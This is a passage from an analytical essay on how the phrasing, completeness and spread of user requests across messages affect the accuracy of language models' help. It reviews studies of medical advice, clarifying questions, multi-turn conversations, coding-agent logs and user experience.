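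An MIT study of patients' messages found that typing errors, extra blank space, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language could all make a model's advice less accurate (Zewe, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). After these style changes, models were 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem themselves, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*.

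The shift toward self-care suggests more than random confusion, which would be expected to push advice both ways. The models may have treated a careless message as a sign of a less serious problem or a less credible patient. Or they may default to recommending self-care whenever a message is hard to read, regardless of who wrote it. The articles were published in 2025, so the models date from that year or earlier.

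*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively, and recommended hedged language. If a doctor has wrongly diagnosed a migraine, a patient who writes "my doctor is sure it's a migraine" may therefore get a worse answer than one who writes "it could be a migraine".

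### Newer models and stored profiles

A short search found no tests comparing how accurately models released in 2025 or 2026 answer users with different levels of education, but such tests may well exist. For example, *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Language models change facts based on the way you talk*.

The closest evidence concerns personal profiles, which matter more now that chatbots can remember facts about a user between conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave models user profiles with ten attributes, including education, profession, health and emotional state. Adding a profile lowered accuracy on arithmetic, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3% for three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The paper does not break this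 result down by education, so the loss could come from any part of the profile or just from the extra text.

Open-ended advice changed much more. Wang and colleagues compiled the options that would be useful to each of 50 invented people on 100 questions. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options when given no information about the person, but only 34% when given their profile. Some users may prefer a shorter list, but they can't tell from it which useful options are missing. The omissions also varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health.

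### Schooling levels in Claude conversations

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset on this question. It sampled one million conversations from the Claude website in November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude itself estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts, and how many to understand the responses. The report then averaged each estimate by country and by US state.

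The two averages had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 states, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude can give sophisticated responses but tends to do so only when users write sophisticated prompts.

Requests that take more schooling to understand tend to get responses that do too, but this is poor evidence that Claude adapts to the person asking, because harder topics raise the level of both. In the report, requests about software needed 13.8 years of schooling to understand, and so did the responses. For help with everyday life, the figures were 9.1 years for requests and 9.4 for responses.

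Suppose those were the only two topics, and that Claude paid no attention to who was asking. If s is the share of a country's conversations that concern software, then:

- The average prompt needs 9.1 + 4.7s years of schooling.
- The average response needs 9.4 + 4.4s years.

A country where 20% of conversations are about software would average 10.0 years for prompts and 10.3 for responses. A country at 50% would average about 11.5 and 11.6. Every country would fall on one straight line, so the correlation would be exactly 1 even though Claude had not adapted to anyone.

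Averaging also hides most of the variation between conversations. If the schooling level of prompts typically varied by 3 years from one conversation to the next, the average of 200 conversations would vary by only about 3/√200 = 0.2 years. Country averages could therefore correlate strongly even if the match within a single conversation were loose. The correlation for individual users could be much lower than 0.92, and we can't calculate it from the country averages.

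The way Appel and colleagues made the estimates could also inflate the correlation. Claude rated both sides of each conversation, so a technical response may have led it to rate the prompts as more advanced. Many conversations also have several turns, and users may pick up terms from Claude's earlier replies.

A prompt's reading level doesn't measure whether the answer is correct or how educated the user is. A professor who asks what to cook for dinner will write a simple prompt. The report's success rates, which Claude also estimated, were 66% for tasks with college-level prompts and 70% for those that needed less than a high-school education. The college-level tasks were also harder, so we can't conclude that simpler prompts get better answers.

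### Separating topic, information and expertise

An experiment could separate these causes by giving a model the same tasks in several versions. The template that Fuentes and Mueller used, a question followed by a sentence about the user, would suit this well. For the parse_date repair, there could be two levels of information, with and without "it should return None". Each would then appear with four endings:

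- no further sentence
- "For reference, I am a software developer."
- "For reference, I am new to programming."
- "For reference, I am writing this on a train."

The sentence about the train is a control for models that, like Llama 3, react to any additional text. Because every task appears in all eight versions, differences in topic can't affect the comparison. The experimenters would test whether the repair works and separately measure the reading level of the explanation. If the beginner gets a simpler explanation and an equally good repair, the model is only simplifying. If the beginner's repair fails more often at both levels of information, the model is giving less accurate help to someone who seems less expert.

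Suppose the true loss for beginners is 2 percentage points, because 4% of repairs go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. The experiment would need about 1,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Running the test on one model at successive stages of training would help identify the cause. If the model learned the habit by imitation, the base model should already show it. If the habit comes from raters' approval, it should appear only after training on ratings, and mostly on questions where many people believe the same wrong answer. The parse_date repair has no popular wrong answer, so testing that last prediction would need questions like those in TruthfulQA.

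Few real users state their profession, so a further version could signal expertise through vocabulary alone, with "raises an exception" in one request and "breaks" in another. Because this changes the wording, it would need control rewrites that vary the wording just as much without making the user sound more or less expert.

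## Whether models ask back when a request is incomplete

The request "parse_date crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves out what the function should do when the input is empty. A model can guess that it should return None, search the project's files for code that relies on the function, or ask the user. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble a question would cause.

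### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong.
- L is the cost of a wrong guess.
- a is the chance that the user's reply settles the matter.
- q is the cost of the question, including the interruption and the wait.

Guessing costs p × L on average. Asking costs q, and if the reply doesn't help, the model still has to guess, so the average total is q + (1 − a) × p × L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

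a × p × L > q.

Suppose the model's guess about parse_date has a 50% chance of being wrong, a wrong repair would waste 30 minutes of the user's time, and the user has a 90% chance of knowing the answer. Asking would then save an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 13.5 minutes. If the question takes 3 minutes of the user's time, the model should ask.

The same rule applies to looking things up, where a is the chance that the search succeeds and q is the time and effort it takes. An agent needs only seconds to search a project for code that calls parse_date, so it should usually search first and ask only if that fails.

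If a wrong repair would waste only 4 minutes, a question is worth just 1.8 minutes, and the model should guess. It can often reduce the time lost to a wrong guess by stating its assumption, for example "I made it return None, but I can raise an error instead." An assistant told to clean up a desktop should ask, because even a 1% chance of destroying 40 hours of work makes a question worth more than 20 minutes.

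The hardest thing for a model to estimate is how likely it is to have read the request correctly. Richter and Papadakis found that repeated attempts at an ambiguous task often share the same wrong reading, so a model that judged its certainty by its own consistency would ask for clarification too rarely.

### Two vague styles that drew different replies

Baek and colleagues studied how often models asked questions when people sought advice in ordinary chats. They started with 1.77 million English opening messages from the public collections WildChat, LMSYS and ShareChat. They used keyword and similarity filters to select 535,612 candidates, then used GPT-4o mini to identify the 16,447 in which someone wanted help with a decision about their own situation.

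Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked each wish or requirement in a request and recorded how specific it was, whether it was firm or flexible, and whether the user could check it before choosing (as with price) or only afterwards (as with comfort). It also counted hedges, commands, named alternatives and statements about the user's situation.

This produced more than 30 features, which the researchers reduced to 19. They then summarised these as six dimensions using factor analysis, which finds features that tend to rise and fall together. The dimensions include how specific a request is, how densely the user states their wishes, and how much the user discloses. The researchers clustered the WildChat requests into six styles along these dimensions and applied the same grouping to the other two collections. Claude Haiku 4.5 also coded the replies, without seeing the requests.

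| Style of request | Requests | Reply gave a direct answer | Reply asked for clarification | Average number of options suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: middling on most dimensions | 2,418 | 67% | 6.7% | 4.0 |
| Open: few requirements the user could check beforehand | 2,408 | 55% | 7.4% | 3.7 |
| Specific: detailed constraints | 4,016 | 59% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| Comparing: names brands or alternatives | 2,975 | 58% | 7.4% | 3.6 |
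| Long and diffuse: much text, few stated wishes | 1,852 | 19% | 8.1% | 0.8 |
| Short, personal and vague | 2,778 | 44% | 11.9% | 2.7 |

Models rarely answered long, diffuse requests directly, but they asked hardly more clarifying questions than at baseline. Short, personal, vague requests drew nearly twice as many questions as the baseline, and they were at least as unspecific as the long ones. Baek and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions depend on how a request is vague, not only on how much information is missing. A model may overlook a gap more easily in a long story than in "I need a laptop for college and don't know where to start."

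That explanation is plausible, but the two groups differ in other ways. Long, diffuse requests made up only 3% of those about personal decisions and recommendations, and 41% of them contained no question mark, so some of the people who wrote them may not have wanted advice. However, Baek and colleagues found that the low rate of direct answers persisted among requests with a question mark, within every topic and at every length. This included requests of 3 to 14 tokens, which are too short to contain a long story, so a low density of stated wishes probably matters more than length.

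The finding about questions is less firm than the finding about answers. After controls for topic, model, length and source, models did not ask significantly more questions in response to long, diffuse requests than to the baseline (p = 0.11), though the reported figures are compatible with odds of a question up to about 1.7 times the baseline's. The coding of direct answers is also fairly rough. In a check on 100 replies, one person's judgements initially agreed with the model's no better than chance, because they had read the definition loosely. Both human coders still found the same contrast between long, diffuse requests and the rest.

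These results are only associations, since nobody expressed the same need in two styles to see whether the reply changed. The logs also include replies from older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Only about 8% of the replies asked for clarification, and the rate was only 12% even for the style that drew the most questions. Many of the decisions not to ask may have been good ones under the rule above, since a list of four laptops is quick to produce and easy to reject. Replies that neither answer nor ask are harder to defend.

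A product could catch many of the long, diffuse requests with a simple filter on either average specificity or word count. A randomly chosen request of this style was less specific than one of another style about 91% of the time, and longer 87% of the time.

### How much good questions help coding agents

Other experiments measure whether a model's questions help when it is told to ask them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 software projects based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each original job had paid at least $4,000.

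The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask any number of questions of a simulated client, another model that has the full requirements. A third model checks each reply for accuracy and for details the agent didn't ask about. Once the agent stops asking questions, it builds the software without further help. The project counts as a success only if the software passes every acceptance test.

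In a separate copy of the session, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, with 512 questions across all the projects. The clarification score from these answers measures whether the agent understood the requirements, regardless of what it then built.

| Model | Projects passed | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
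| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 projects per model, small gaps in the results are weak evidence of a real difference between models. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra (58% to 76%) and Claude Opus 5 (53% to 72%) largely overlap. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage, because it helped write the tasks, the requirement questions and the tests.

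Li and colleagues also measured how much asking questions helped two of the models. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of projects without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking closed about 62% of the gap between no questions and full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The remaining gap is large, given that the client was patient and knew all the requirements.

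The scores without questions probably exaggerate the benefit of asking. The acceptance tests rely on a specific start command and specific input and output formats, and the agent has to get some of these details from the client. An agent that chose a different command name could fail every test, although a real client might accept the program or fix the name in a minute.

The agents also misunderstood some of what the client told them. Across the models, 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client fully disclosed still led to wrong answers in the separate session. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly, but its software failed the matching tests.

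Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified without some kinds of information. In a sample of 700 rewrites, the missing information lowered the success rate of a coding agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open model, from 43.8% to 23.7%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then estimated how strongly each kind of information predicted success. Details of the error, such as the message or the place where the code crashed, ranked highest, followed by guidance on how to implement the fix. The expected behaviour ranked fairly low, which seems to conflict with the large benefit that Kim and colleagues found from stating it. But Kim and colleagues always kept the observed failure in the request, so they could not have found that the failure matters most. Their matched comparison is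 also a more direct test than this ranking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the order is only suggestive.

A question about something important doesn't help if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions were usually about things a user could see or copy, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) or a Python version. Unanswerable ones were about internals, such as the order in which hidden components run.

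CLARITI is a small model, with 8 billion parameters, trained using these findings to write only clarifying questions. Its training rewarded questions that were new, specific to the report, answerable, and about information that had predicted success. For each of 250 incomplete reports, a simulated user answered CLARITI's questions before the same coding agent began work.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
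|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | none |

CLARITI recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. Its result differed from GPT-5's by only three tasks, but it asked 41% fewer questions.

One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or came from TeX glue, the stretchable space that the typesetting program uses to fill out a line. Few people who report such a bug would know. For another report, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that were unanswerable.

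Even so, only about 37% of the questions from either model were answerable. That suggests roughly 1.9 useful questions per task from GPT-5 and 1.1 from CLARITI, with the rest wasting the user's time. However, a real user could answer some questions that the original report doesn't cover.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also claim that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its input with useless text, but their evidence is weak. A version trained without the reward for answerability solved 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions. However, 34% of its questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, which raised success to 29.6%. Something other than the share of answerable questions must therefore account for much of that difference.

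### When the facts arrive over several messages

Users often volunteer more facts after the model has replied. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a request arrives in pieces. They split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into short messages, with the general aim first.

One example is an arithmetic problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. The opening message asks only how long he will take to get ready. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. If a model answers before the message about melting arrives, its answer will probably be 3 hours. The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 of the 20 snowballs he makes each hour melt, so he gains only 12 an hour.

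GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one new fact per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The tested model was not told that more facts were coming. For comparison, it was also tested separately with the original instruction and with a single message listing all the facts. The list was included to check whether splitting and rewording the instruction did any harm by themselves.

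Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each version. Every model did worse when it received the facts gradually, losing an average of 39% of its original score. When the facts came in a single list, models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1's results were close to the average.

| Task | Original instruction | All facts in one list | Facts over several messages |
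|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The loss occurred even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that a model could try an answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

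Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile of the ten) fell by only about 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that did badly in one conversation might therefore do well in another with the same facts.

Laban and colleagues suggest that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their own earlier answers. One of their experiments supports this well. After giving all the facts, the user repeated them in a final message. GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still far below the 90.9 it scored with the same facts in a new conversation. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier exchange must have lowered its score. Users can avoid this by starting a new conversation with all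 the facts in one message.

In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable when the facts were split across just two messages. But performance did not clearly drop on a translation task in which each message added sentences that the model could translate separately.

The simulated user makes it hard to know how large the loss would be in practice. Each message reveals at most one fact, so a model that sensibly asks for three gets only one. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a 2026 study that uses the same design with document search, the simulated user's instructions are to be "inherently lazy" and to volunteer nothing. Many real users would be more helpful, but real users also change their minds, misunderstand questions and give up. For such reasons, Laban and colleagues think their figure probably underestimates the loss.

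Newer models seem to do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, down from 39% in the earlier models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Other recent tests mostly point the same way, though each measures something slightly different:

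- *SCB* (2026) used split instructions with voice assistants. Four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 points lower than when they got all the facts in one list. But GPT-4o Realtime, which lost 5 points on that comparison, did better with split instructions than with the original ones (76.6% and 70.0%).
- *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversations of several turns than its own single-turn performance would suggest. This was general chat and not a test of missing facts.
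- *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents on an opening request and two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Part of the fall may come from the grading, because the judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests.

Two 2026 papers propose different remedies for the drop in performance when instructions are split across turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and how models interpret it. It argues on theoretical grounds that larger models alone won't close this gap, and proposes using a second model to rewrite the conversation as an explicit instruction. *Found in Conversation* reports training models to hold back their answer until they had the facts, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. This result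 is compatible with the argument about larger models, because targeted training doesn't make a model larger. It suggests that much of the drop, at least in small models, comes from a tendency to answer too early rather than an inability to do the task.

### How single-turn tests score a question

A single-turn test sends one message and grades the reply. If the model replies "Should an empty string return None or raise an error?", there is no repair to grade, so the test fails the model. It also fails a model whose repair raises an error and breaks the import job, but passes one that guesses None without any evidence.

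A hypothetical comparison shows how misleading this can be. In a test of 100 requests, 40 lack a fact the model needs to know what the user wants. Two models each solve 90% of tasks when they know what the user wants. When a fact is missing, one model always guesses and is right half the time, while the other always asks.

| | Model that guesses | Model that asks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in a single-turn test | 54 + 18 = 72 | 54 |
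| Solved if the user answers every question | 72 | 90 |
| Tasks done on a wrong assumption | 20 | 0 |
| Questions for the user | 0 | 40 |

The guessing model scores well ahead on the single-turn test, although the other model solves more tasks once the user replies. Which one is better to work with depends on how much time wrong assumptions and questions take up. If a wrong assumption wastes 30 minutes and a question takes 3, the 20 wrong assumptions waste 600 minutes and the 40 questions take 120. If a wrong assumption wastes only 4 minutes, that 600 falls to 80, and some users would reasonably prefer the model that never interrupts.

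When a benchmark's descriptions are complete, models have nothing to ask, so the benchmark doesn't penalise questions. But it also doesn't test what a model would do if a fact were missing, so a model that always guesses could get the same score as one that asks when necessary.

Allowing several turns doesn't fully solve this. SWE-Clar and the CLARITI experiments prompt models to ask questions, so they measure how useful the questions are, not whether a model would ask unprompted. Laban and colleagues don't tell models to ask, but they score the best attempt, so a wrong early answer doesn't lower the score if a later one is right. The early answer may matter more to a user whose agent has already acted on it by changing code or sending an email.

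## Why people judge the same model differently

Most people judge a model by its replies to their own requests. Those replies are a small sample of what the model can do, and the sample depends on each person's habits, work and luck.

Suppose Ruth and Owen give the same 50 coding tasks to the same model over a month. The model solves 90% of tasks when it interprets the request correctly. In ten of the tasks, as in the parse_date repair, the right result depends on a fact that only the user knows. Ruth always states that fact. Owen's terse requests leave it out, and the model guesses it correctly two times out of three.

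- Ruth gets 50 × 0.9 = 45 tasks solved, or 90%.
- Owen gets 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 36 + 6 = 42 tasks solved, or 84%.

The 6-point difference is close to the average loss Kim and colleagues found with sparse requests. It may feel larger to Owen, who sees 8 failures while Ruth sees 5. His three extra failures are also likely to be irritating ones, in which the code runs but does something he didn't want.

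These are averages, and real months would vary. Even if both wrote full requests, their failure counts would differ by three or more about 40% of the time by chance. So neither Owen nor Ruth can tell from one month's work whether the way they write requests is responsible for their good or bad results.

### Requests now leave more unsaid

Owen's habit is common among developers. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of the real coding requests they examined gave little beyond the problem itself. Chatbot users also seem to spell out less than they once did. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the prompts, GPT-5.5 made a second pass, and the researchers checked the labels.

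About 98% of the prompts in both years asked for information or a task. The table shows the form these requests took. The last four rows give shares of all requests, calculated from the published counts. A few prompts combine a question with a command and appear in two rows.

| Form of the request | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Translate the song" | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question seeking information | "Who wrote this song" | 32.3% | 31.4% |
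| Statement | "I need this song translated" | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question asking for a task | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | "Translation into French" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material alone | Song lyrics with no instruction | 3.9% | 7.6% |

Fragments and bare pasted material together rose from about 8% to 17% of requests. Šekrst and Karlić class the last four rows as indirect. That class is much broader than the hints that lowered email assistants' scores, because it includes requests like "Can you translate this song?", which leave no doubt about what the user wants.

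The largest change was in the share of task requests that left the action implied, which rose 14.9 points, from 37.1% to 52.0%. Part of the rise came from follow-up messages such as "Continue", which rely on the earlier conversation and made up more of the 2025 sample. Among first messages alone, the share rose 12.2 points, from 32.4% to 44.6%. The samples had only 296 and 251 such messages, so the true change could plausibly be from about 4 to 20 points.

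Šekrst and Karlić found that users now name the action they want less often. They conclude that users supply less of a request's content because they trust the model to work it out, but they did not measure whether users also state fewer facts. A request that names no action can still contain more useful information than one that does. For example, "parse_date should return None on an empty string" tells the model what the function should do, which "Fix parse_date" does not. A user who pastes a whole file with no instruction may also give the model more information than one who writes a polite sentence.

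The sample may also be skewed because it comes from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to make public, and people may prefer to share chats that went well or amused them. ChatGPT also gained many users between 2023 and 2025, so newcomers with different habits could have produced the whole change even if no individual changed how they wrote.

In a preliminary sample from Reddit forums where people discuss prompting, Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend, towards more explicit requests. People probably post their most elaborate prompts on such forums. But if the two groups really are making increasingly different requests, their experiences of the same model may be growing more different too.

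### What developers do when an agent gets it wrong

The message logs of coding agents also record how users react. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who installed a tool that records their work with agents and publishes it alongside the code. The collection was first released in April 2026 and by September held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts.

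In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Across all the agents, 59.4% of the code they wrote ended up in users' saved changes, and users deleted most of the rest.

Other results from the same dataset are more favourable than those figures, which sound like evidence of a poor tool. When a model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Human ratings of 100 sessions gave a similar result. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore both support their views with accurate figures from this dataset.

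The figures are compatible because an objection often doesn't mean that the session failed. Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections of the work, and reports that something is broken as objections. A correction can just supply a fact that the first request left out. If Owen replies "it should return None" and gets the right repair, the log records an objection, but the session may well have succeeded. What he tells his colleagues will depend partly on whether he remembers the nuisance of correcting the model or the result.

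The most common type of user in the data was the "expert nitpicker", the researchers' term for someone with a stable goal who keeps correcting the details. Many of the objections may therefore reflect high standards. But some sessions went badly. In one that scored 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. In the 50 lowest-rated sessions, users had often stopped the agent before it delivered anything, or the agent had done work unrelated to the request.

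The success ratings are probably too high, because a developer who discards all of the agent's work usually leaves no record in the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. The people most likely to become sceptics are therefore the most likely to be missing. The developers are also early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes the recording tool.

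### When the public asked chatbots for medical advice

Coding logs can't show how well the same model would have done without the user. A medical experiment at Oxford made that comparison. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

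Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best action for each. The choices ran from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario could involve. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, consulted their source, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

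| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named one in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

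Information disappeared at two stages. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they relied on what a participant told them, a drop of 26 percentage points. The participants' own answers then named a relevant condition less often than the models had in conversation, by at least another 34 points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those the participant never added more symptoms. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to say. One participant held back facts on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against them later.

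The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. They would have had good reason to form opposite opinions of the model, although neither request was noticeably worse.

The second loss happened when participants chose among the model's suggestions, and had little to do with their requests. In a typical conversation, the model suggested about 2.2 conditions, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that participants then put in their answers, 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which fits the earlier finding that confident wording and long explanations raise trust whether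 or not the answer is right.

The drop from 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for participants using them probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had more chances to be correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked to name all the relevant ones may well have listed more. The choice of action is a fairer comparison, because models and participants both had to pick one of five. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56.3% and participants using them at most 44.2%, though the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically significant.

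Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their success at naming conditions also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier experiments on clarifying questions and split instructions, which relied on simulated users.

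The data are from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better when tested alone, and they may also be better at getting information out of people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first rough description and a well-formed question the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

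Some evidence suggests that models from late 2025 still do better when someone has gathered and organized the information for them. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested both models on patients with low back pain, and both generally did better with structured clinical information than with the main complaint alone. DeepSeek gave more accurate first diagnoses from the complaint alone, while ChatGPT reasoned better from the structured information. A patient who enters only a complaint and a doctor who enters structured information could therefore disagree about which model is better, and each could be right for their own kind of request.

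On their website, Bean and colleagues summarise their result as "chatbots still make terrible doctors". That seems too harsh on the models, which did well at naming conditions when they were given the full facts. It was closer to the truth as advice to the public in 2024, because a patient benefits only from what remains after both losses.

### Do experienced users succeed because they have learned?

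If poor requests cause many failures, people should get better results as they gain experience. Anthropic (2026) looked for this pattern in a week of February conversations on the Claude website for the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index. Claude judged from each conversation's transcript whether it had succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users.

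Experienced users also used Claude more for their jobs and less for personal matters, and their prompts took more schooling to understand. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

Learning is a natural explanation. Someone who has seen a model guess wrong a few times may start to include "it should return None" without thinking. Experienced users were also more likely to refine a result over several messages and less likely to hand over the whole job in a single instruction.

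But the same gap could appear if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, and that these rates never change. The newcomers average 70%. If 60% of the more successful half are still using the product after six months, but only 30% of the less successful half, the average among those who remain is (0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60) / 0.9 = 73.3%. Departures alone would then produce a gap of 3.3 points, about the size of the one Anthropic found within tasks.

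Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this problem, because those who stay may be better at the task or have an easier version of it. Early adopters may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and says it expects to distinguish them from learning over time. That would require following the same people from their first week, including those who leave. There is also some doubt about Claude's judgements of success, because a clearly stated goal makes it easier for Claude to detect that the goal was met.

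I suspect some of the gap comes from people learning to state the result they want, which improves code and is an easy habit to pick up. The data don't show how much of the gap this explains.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than time on the platform. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task. A second measure was whether the session succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's confirmation.

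| Success measure | Users rated as novices | Users rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, with firm evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partly succeeded | 77% | 91–92% |

These rates adjust for the kind and value of the work, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. A background in programming made much less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software jobs showed firm evidence of success, compared with 29% of those run by everyone else.

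The measure of expertise is partly circular, though. Claude judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. If a session goes wrong and Claude has to keep correcting the user, the user will look like a novice. The table therefore probably overstates how much expertise contributes to success.

### Do sceptics simply prompt badly?

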